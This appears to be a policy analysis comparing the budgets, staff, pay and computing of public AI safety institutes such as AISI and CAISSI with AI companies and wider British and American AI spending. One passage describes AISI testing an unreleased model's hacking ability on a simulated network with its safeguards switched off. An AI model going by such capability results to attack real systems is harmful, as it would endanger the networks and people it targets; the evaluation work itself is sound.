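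A hypothetical company has 5,000 employees. Of these, 40 research how to keep future models under control, 60 test models for dangerous abilities, 150 train models to behave well, 200 work on security and 250 deal with customers who misuse its products. The company could truthfully report 40 safety staff or 700, which is 0.8 percent or 14 percent of its workforce. Only the 60 testers do the main work of an institute like AISI. AISI's 100 or so technical staff would outnumber the company's testing team but equal only about a seventh of its widest safety count.

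The institutes also count their staff differently. AISI's figure covers only technical staff, while the EU AI Office's includes people who promote AI and Japan's includes people with second jobs at other public bodies.

Even if an institute had as many staff as a company's safety team, the two would differ in computing power. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's data centres have the computing power of about 1.7 million H100 chips. The secure testing cluster that the Federation of American Scientists has discussed for CAISSI would have at most 512 advanced chips. A company's safety researchers get only part of its computing power, but even 1 percent of OpenAI's would be the equivalent of about 17,000 H100s.

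### Pay for the same skills

The America First Policy Institute puts median pay for a software engineer at an AI company at more than $500,000 a year. That is at least 2.6 times the top of AISI's usual pay range, about three times what NIST offers for its best-paid new technical posts, and more than four times the top salary in the EU AI Office's 2025 job postings. The comparisons are inexact because company pay often includes shares, which may lose value, and because a software engineer may not have the skills to test a model for biological or cyber risks. People with those skills could well earn more.

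Raising the salaries of 100 technical staff from the top of AISI's pay range to $500,000 each would cost about $31 million a year, or 38 percent of its budget. Paying 25 people at CAISI $500,000 each would cost $12.5 million, more than Congress gives the centre in total.

Companies could also raise their offers in response. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts yearly revenue per employee at roughly $14 million for Anthropic and $6.5 million for OpenAI. A $500,000 salary is less than 4 percent of Anthropic's figure and less than 8 percent of OpenAI's. Institutes therefore probably can't outbid the companies, and have to recruit people who want public work or early access to many companies' models.

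### A cheap run on an expensive test

The best recent evidence on testing costs comes from Zero Energy, a simulated company network that AISI built to measure how well AI models can hack. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes it as better defended than the institute's earlier networks, with no deliberately planted way in. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the network took five months to design, build and secure, with help from the security firm SpecterOps. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design.

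| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | | |
| GPT-6 Astra | All 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | All 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

At those medians, the 23 successful runs cost about $6,700 in model usage, less than 0.01 percent of AISI's yearly budget. The whole test must have cost far more. Five specialists working on it for all five months at $200,000 a year each would have cost about $417,000, some 60 times as much as the runs.

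An institute's small budget relative to a company's is therefore poor evidence that it can't test the company's models. CAISSI could also have paid for these runs out of its $10 million. Building the network would have been harder, because it would have needed five specialists, a fifth of CAISSI's staff of 25.

Building tests is also becoming a regular expense. A model first completed AISI's earlier network, The Last Ones, in April 2026. Its far harder replacement, Zero Energy, lasted only until the autumn models, though AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had expected it "to hold for a lot longer". Once every new model passes a test, AISI can no longer use it to tell which is more capable. Replacing a $417,000 network every five months would cost only about $1 million a year, and finding people who can build one is probably the bigger problem.

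### Costs that rise with capability

Zero Energy is a single test, and an institute needs many. *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published by AISI, reports that runs on smaller hacking tasks cost about $10 on average and less than $60 at most. Each run could use up to 50 million tokens, the fragments of words that models read and write. AISI attributes the expense to the number of tasks and repeats needed for a reliable result. A set of 100 tasks, each run ten times, would cost about $10,000 per model at the average price.

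AISI's *More compute, more capability* finds that an AI agent uses thousands of tokens on a task that takes a person a minute, millions on one that takes an hour and billions on one that takes a week. These figures come from hacking and software tasks and vary a lot from one task to the next.

With a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task, the best models could reliably do hacking tasks that take a person about two hours. With 50 million, the estimate rose to 14 hours. About 8 percent of the tasks in AISI's hacking set needed more than 10 million tokens, so a cheaper test capped at that level would have recorded them as failures. Success also rises by roughly the same amount each time the limit doubles, so each further improvement costs about twice as much as the last.

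The cost of long test runs is a good reason to worry about a small budget. At $10 to $60 per 50 million tokens, a run of a billion tokens would cost $200 to $1,200. Running 100 tasks of that length ten times each would cost $200,000 to $1.2 million per model, and testing ten models a year would cost $2 million to $12 million. AISI could afford that, since the top of the range is 15 percent of its budget. CAISSI might not be able to, and even the $5.7 million for computing in IFP's staffing model would cover only the lower part of the range.

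Prices may fall, however. GPT-6.2 Astra solved Zero Energy for 61 percent less than GPT-6 Astra. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* notes that running evaluations is getting cheaper, but that models can make good use of more and more tokens. It isn't clear which effect will be larger. On some tasks, more tokens help little. On a set of health-care questions, for example, every model AISI tested stopped improving within its usual token limit.

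Spending more doesn't always produce a better measurement either. In a web-browsing test described in Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck*, one combination of model and supporting software cost $1,577 and completed 40 percent of the tasks, while another cost $171 and completed 42 percent. An institute with good engineers can therefore save much of its computing budget, which is another reason staff matter more than chips.

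Someone also has to work out what happened in each run. A team at AISI analysed 6,390 test records, many of them equivalent to dozens of pages of text. At 20 minutes each, one person would need 2,130 hours to review them, more than a working year. The team looked for problems such as refusals and faulty tools, which can make a model score below its true capability. AI can do some of the reading, but experts then have to check its work.

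A secure building to hold model weights may be the largest single cost. The Federation of American Scientists has proposed a centre that includes one, and setting up the centre would cost at least 15 times CAISSI's current annual budget. An institute can avoid most of this expense by testing models only on the companies' own servers.

### Access that money can't buy

AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November, before its public release and with its safeguards against hacking switched off. OpenAI had to agree to both conditions. With the safeguards on, the model might have refused to attack the network, and AISI would have learned little about what it could do if a user got round them. The 12 runs took a median of 15.4 hours each, so AISI must have run several at once to finish in four days. An institute with less computing power or fewer staff might not have finished before the model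 came out.

Companies can also give institutes free credits to use their models, as some have promised to do for Britain's planned biosecurity laboratory. A budget ratio should count these credits among the institute's resources, at the price it would otherwise have paid. Credits for the successful Zero Energy runs would have been worth about $6,700. Credits for the year of long tests described above could be worth more than CAISSI's whole appropriation. The company under test could also end those tests by withdrawing the credits. A bigger budget would remove that risk, because the institute could buy ordinary model usage like any other customer.

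A safety institute can't simply buy an unreleased model. It can instead test open-weight models, which anyone can download without the developer's permission. The AI Security Institute found that two leading Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, were about as good at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier. An institute that had to wait for an equivalent open model would therefore learn about a new danger months after the public could use the closed model. The EU AI Office is better placed because it can demand access by law.

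Dependence on companies may also affect what an institute is willing to publish, since a developer could refuse access after a damaging report. The Zero Energy results are weak evidence on this because, although they were alarming and AISI published them, they supported the "Critical" rating for hacking ability that OpenAI had already given the model. It would be harder for AISI to publish a finding that a model was more dangerous than its developer had admitted.

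## Safety work that institute budgets do not show

For fiscal year 2026, Congress told NIST to spend at least $55 million on AI research and measurement. Up to $10 million of that was for the American safety institute, then called CAISI and now CAISSI. That leaves at least $45 million for other AI work at NIST, some of it on safety. The institute's budget therefore understates American public spending on AI safety, because it excludes that work and whatever science funders, security agencies and regulators spend on safety.

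British sources allow a fuller count of safety spending. Britain's main AI research, computing and company programmes have 7.5 to 12 times as much funding as AISI. Including other bodies' safety work lowers the multiple to between 5.9 and 9.4. If defences against AI-enabled attacks also count as safety, it falls to between 2.6 and 4.1.

### The rest of NIST's AI money

In slides prepared in March, NIST (2026) divides its AI work between CAISI and its much older Information Technology Laboratory. In January 2023, months before the government announced the institute, NIST published its AI Risk Management Framework, voluntary guidance for organisations that build or use AI. The institute's budget therefore can't include the cost of writing the framework.

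Counting the full $55 million for NIST's AI research, instead of only the institute's $10 million, changes the ratio to that year's chip appropriation from 1:660 to 1:120. The second ratio probably overstates safety spending, because much of that research may have little to do with dangerous abilities or loss of control. Congress did not specify how much of the other $45 million was for safety.

MacKenzie wrote in *Minibus Boosts Funding for Key Tech Agencies, Programs* that the bill gave NIST "up to" $55 million, but the explanatory statement, which Federal Budget IQ quotes, makes that amount a minimum.

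### Research funders

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public funder of high-risk research, has put £59 million into Safeguarded AI, a programme it began in order to build AI systems with mathematical guarantees of safety. That is almost as much as AISI's £60 million budget for 2026/27. ARIA planned to give £18 million to a non-profit to develop the machine learning and paid for up to five teams to prepare proposals, but later cancelled that part of the programme.

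ARIA explains in *Safeguarded AI* that advanced AI had improved faster than the agency projected. Its Safeguarded AI programme now pays for tools that help AI agents produce software with machine-checked proofs of correctness, and in May 2026 ARIA narrowed the programme's focus to cybersecurity. Software without exploitable flaws would limit what an AI hacker could do, and the proofs could help people trust code that AI wrote. But the programme is now less about making AI systems themselves safe. An analyst could reasonably have classified it as AI safety in 2024 and as cybersecurity in 2026, although its budget is still £59 million.

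Other funders' spending on safety research is harder to identify. UKRI plans to spend £1,584 million on AI over the four years to March 2030, rising from £244 million in the first year to £524 million in the last, but its tables do not list safety separately. If 5 percent went to safety research, that would be £79 million, a third of AISI's original £240 million for the same years.

The US National Science Foundation's spending on AI safety is also hard to count. Its 2027 budget request lists AI and "Secure and Trustworthy Cyberspace" among its agency-wide investments, but neither heading gives a total for AI safety, and a grant for protecting AI models from attackers might fit under either. Defence research is harder still to count because some of it is secret. The EU's €1.5 billion a year for AI research includes work on robustness and security, also without a separate figure.

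The Canadian institute's C$50 million already pays for the academic research that CIFAR manages, so adding those grants to it would count the same money twice.

### The Alignment Project

The AI Security Institute (AISI) leads the Alignment Project, a fund for research on keeping AI systems under human control and making them do what people intend. The fund launched in July 2025 with just over £15 million and had grown to £27 million when it made its first awards, according to AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. More than 800 applicants competed for 60 grants, which average about £450,000.

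Adding the £27 million to the institutes' budgets would count some money twice, because the institutes contributed part of it. The funders include the British, Canadian and Australian institutes, as well as CIFAR, UKRI and ARIA. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and several philanthropic funders also contributed. OpenAI gave £5.6 million, but AISI's announcement doesn't list the other contributions, so it is impossible to separate public money from private or to remove the double counting.

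Some of the money also goes abroad, to recipients including economists at Yale and MIT, physicists at Stanford, and LawZero, a non-profit that Yoshua Bengio founded. An analyst could therefore count work at American universities as British spending, based on who pays, or as American capacity, based on where the researchers are.

The Alignment Project's £27 million is not regular funding. On its *The Alignment Project* page, the AI Security Institute says a similar programme in 2026 is unlikely, though it expects to offer other academic grants. Spreading the £27 million over several years would imply a continuing commitment that the funders have not made.

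AISI's smaller grant schemes create the same risk of double counting. The UK Government's *Cutting-Edge Research on AI Security bolstered with new Challenge Fund* announced £5 million in March 2025 for grants of up to £200,000. AISI runs the scheme, so its budget almost certainly includes the money. In another round, two parts of UKRI assessed more than 300 applications before AISI chose 20 projects. Anyone compiling safety grants from both organisations' records could count those projects twice.

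### Security agencies and regulators

Security agencies rarely put a price on their AI work. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) describes two pilots in which government teams used advanced AI to find and fix more than 1,000 potential weaknesses in public systems. The National Cyber Security Centre is also working with AISI on how to respond if AI agents cause a serious incident. The announcement gives no cost for the pilots or the joint work with AISI. The same staff may also deal with ordinary cyberattacks, in which case even the agencies might struggle to work out how much of their spending goes on AI.

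Regulators usually have published budgets, but much of the money pays for work other than AI safety. For 2026 Congress gave $235 million to the Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces American export controls. That is about 23 times the American safety institute's maximum funding. MacKenzie cites reports that the bureau's earlier lack of money contributed to widespread smuggling of AI chips. Stopping the smuggling could keep powerful models out of dangerous hands. But the bureau also controls exports of many goods unrelated to AI, and the chip controls are partly meant to preserve America's lead over China.

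### Free time on public computers

Researchers who use a public supercomputer may pay nothing, in which case their computing doesn't appear in a safety budget. Britain's AI Research Resource provides this kind of access to researchers, businesses and start-ups, according to the UK Government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* progress report.

The managers of these machines count GPU hours rather than pounds. In three months, start-ups asked for more than 67 million hours, according to Sovereign AI's *We're DOUBLING Compute Access for the UK's Most Ambitious AI Startups* (2026). At a rental price of $2 an hour, those hours would cost $134 million, or about £100 million. The government may not grant all of them, and the applicants were building products, not testing AI for dangers. But at the same price, 5 million hours for safety researchers would cost $10 million, as much as the American institute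 gets in a year.

Counting safety researchers' computing time as safety spending means subtracting its cost from the industrial programme, which already includes the cost of the machines. If safety researchers used 5 percent of the £750 million Edinburgh supercomputer, for example, £37.5 million should move from the industrial total to the safety total. The same problem exists on a smaller scale in the United States, where Congress provided $30 million for the National AI Research Resource. It gives researchers and students computing and data, and some of them may study safety.

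### Why £200 million in credits is not £200 million

The British government's new AI Biosecurity Lab will be an independent non-profit, so its money is outside AISI's budget. The Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026) gives a headline figure of up to £300 million. The government will provide £100 million, OpenAI £100 million in computing and model credits, and Anthropic up to £100 million in model credits, access and technical support. Stan (2026) pointed out in *UK funds £100m AI biosecurity lab with OpenAI and Anthropic* that the companies' share is not cash and that the government had not said how long its own £100 million must last.

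Nvidia made a similar offer earlier that month. The News International's *Nvidia pledges $250 million in compute resources to boost UK AI safety* (2026) reports that Nvidia will provide $50 million of computing a year for five years through British cloud companies. Much of it will go to university projects. At $1.34 to the pound, the three companies' offers total up to £387 million, more than the £360 million AISI is due to receive by March 2030.

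That comparison greatly overstates what the companies are giving, because credits counted at list price are worth less than the same amount of cash. The lab can't pay a biologist with OpenAI credits or spend them on a competitor's model. It may also receive more credits than it can use. GPT-6.2 Astra typically needed $168 per attempt at AISI's hardest hacking test, so £100 million would pay for almost 800,000 attempts. Biological research may need longer runs, but a lab with £100 million in cash would be very unlikely to spend another £200 million on AI models.

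List prices can also be higher than what a large customer would negotiate. The gift costs the company even less, since it pays only to run the models and loses only the sales it would otherwise have made to the lab. Because each company sets its own prices, it has some control over how generous its gift looks.

Suppose the lab receives £200 million in credits and would otherwise have spent £15 million of its own money on models. The first £15 million of credits is worth its full value, because it frees the same amount of cash for salaries or equipment. The lab spends another £60 million of credits on experiments that it values at only a third of their price, or £20 million. It never uses the remaining £125 million. The gift is then worth £35 million to the lab.

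Some in-kind support has no obvious market price and could be worth more than its stated value. OpenAI's offer includes access to its most capable relevant models through a biodefence programme, and the lab might not be able to buy that access at any price. Anthropic's technical support could save months of work.

Taxpayers don't pay for the credits, so a ratio of public budgets should leave them out, but an estimate of what the lab can do should include them at their value to the lab.

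### Institute spending that is not about safety

Institute budgets can also overstate safety spending. NIST's March slides list five focus areas for CAISI: helping AI spread through the American economy, encouraging other countries to adopt American AI, tracking competition with China, supporting secure deployment, and protecting American AI from adversaries. Many people would call only the last two safety work, and some would exclude the last. If each area received an equal share, those two would receive $4 million of the centre's $10 million. The 2026 chip appropriation is 660 times the centre's whole budget and would be 1,650 times that $4 million.

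The division is probably less stark, since one test can serve several purposes. An evaluation of a Chinese model may show both how far China has progressed and whether the model could help someone build a weapon. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, the advocacy group that published *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, praised the centre's attention to the risks of "both domestic and foreign models".

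AISI has mixed purposes too. The government presented AISI's Challenge Fund as a way to increase public trust and speed up the adoption of AI. Narayan (2026) said in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* that AISI would have a significant role in technical standards. A good standard for testing models makes them safer, and it may also help British companies sell abroad.

Some industrial and research funding goes towards making AI more reliable. The UK Government's *UK backs new AI labs to make technology cheaper, more reliable* announced up to £60 million over six years for two university-linked research labs, as well as computing worth tens of millions of pounds. Improving reliability may make AI safer, but cutting its cost won't necessarily do so, so an analyst comparing budgets could count the grant as safety spending, count it as industrial spending, or split it between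 the two.

### Three definitions for Britain

Britain is the best country for testing different definitions of safety spending because the Treasury and UKRI have published amounts for most of the relevant programmes. The narrow definition counts only AISI. The middle one adds other bodies' work on making AI reliable or catching AI systems that escape control. The broad one also counts the two new research labs and defences against attacks and diseases that AI could make worse.

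| Item, £ million | Narrow | Middle | Broad |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, including the October 2026 money | 360 | 360 | 360 |
| ARIA's Safeguarded AI | | 59 | 59 |
| National Agentic Security Unit | | 40 | 40 |
| National AI Biosecurity Initiative | | | 165 |
| National Exposure and Real-Time Vulnerability Centre | | | 70 |
| National Cyber Shield | | | 60 |
| Cyber security in public services | | | 24 |
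| Government Cyber Action Plan | | | 210 |
| Two AI research labs | | | 40 |
| **Total** | **360** | **459** | **1,028** |
| Ratio to the lower industrial total | 1 to 7.5 | 1 to 5.9 | 1 to 2.6 |
| Ratio to the higher industrial total | 1 to 12 | 1 to 9.4 | 1 to 4.1 |

The ratios cover April 2026 to March 2030, the same four years that Highways Magazine gives for the AI Opportunities Action Plan's £2 billion. The table assumes that all the October money and the Cyber Action Plan fall in that period. It includes all £59 million for Safeguarded AI, although ARIA spent some of it earlier. The labs' £40 million is the four-year share of their £60 million, and the broad ratios remove it from the industrial side.

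The lower industrial total, £2.7 billion, applies if all of UKRI's AI money is part of programmes already counted, and the higher one, £4.3 billion, applies if none of it is. The overlap seems fairly small, because UKRI's tables list the Edinburgh supercomputer separately from the £1,584 million for AI, and UKRI describes the science department's £1 billion for public computing as complementing its own investment. The last row is therefore probably closer to the truth, even though scientists in other fields will also use the Edinburgh machine.

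The middle definition best matches what most people mean by AI safety. It narrows the ratio by only about a fifth, so AISI's budget is a reasonable proxy for the British safety spending whose amount is known. The American institute's budget is a worse proxy for US safety spending, since the institute gets at most 18 percent of NIST's minimum funding for AI.

Most of the change under the broad definition comes from cyber and biological defences that Britain would need anyway. Defining industrial spending equally broadly would offset some of that change. For example, UKRI plans to spend £718 million on advanced connectivity, semiconductors and cybersecurity. Adding that money to the higher industrial total would widen the broad ratio from 1:4.1 to 1:4.8, although some of the cybersecurity research arguably counts as safety spending.

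The table leaves out the Alignment Project and AISI's own grants to avoid counting money twice. It also omits the National Cyber Security Centre's staff, early access to unreleased models and safety researchers' time on public computers, because none has a published price. The biggest omission may be safety research within UKRI's AI budget. If this research made up 5 percent of that budget, the middle ratio to the higher industrial total would narrow from 1:9.4 to 1:7.8. At 10 percent, it would narrow to 1:6.7.
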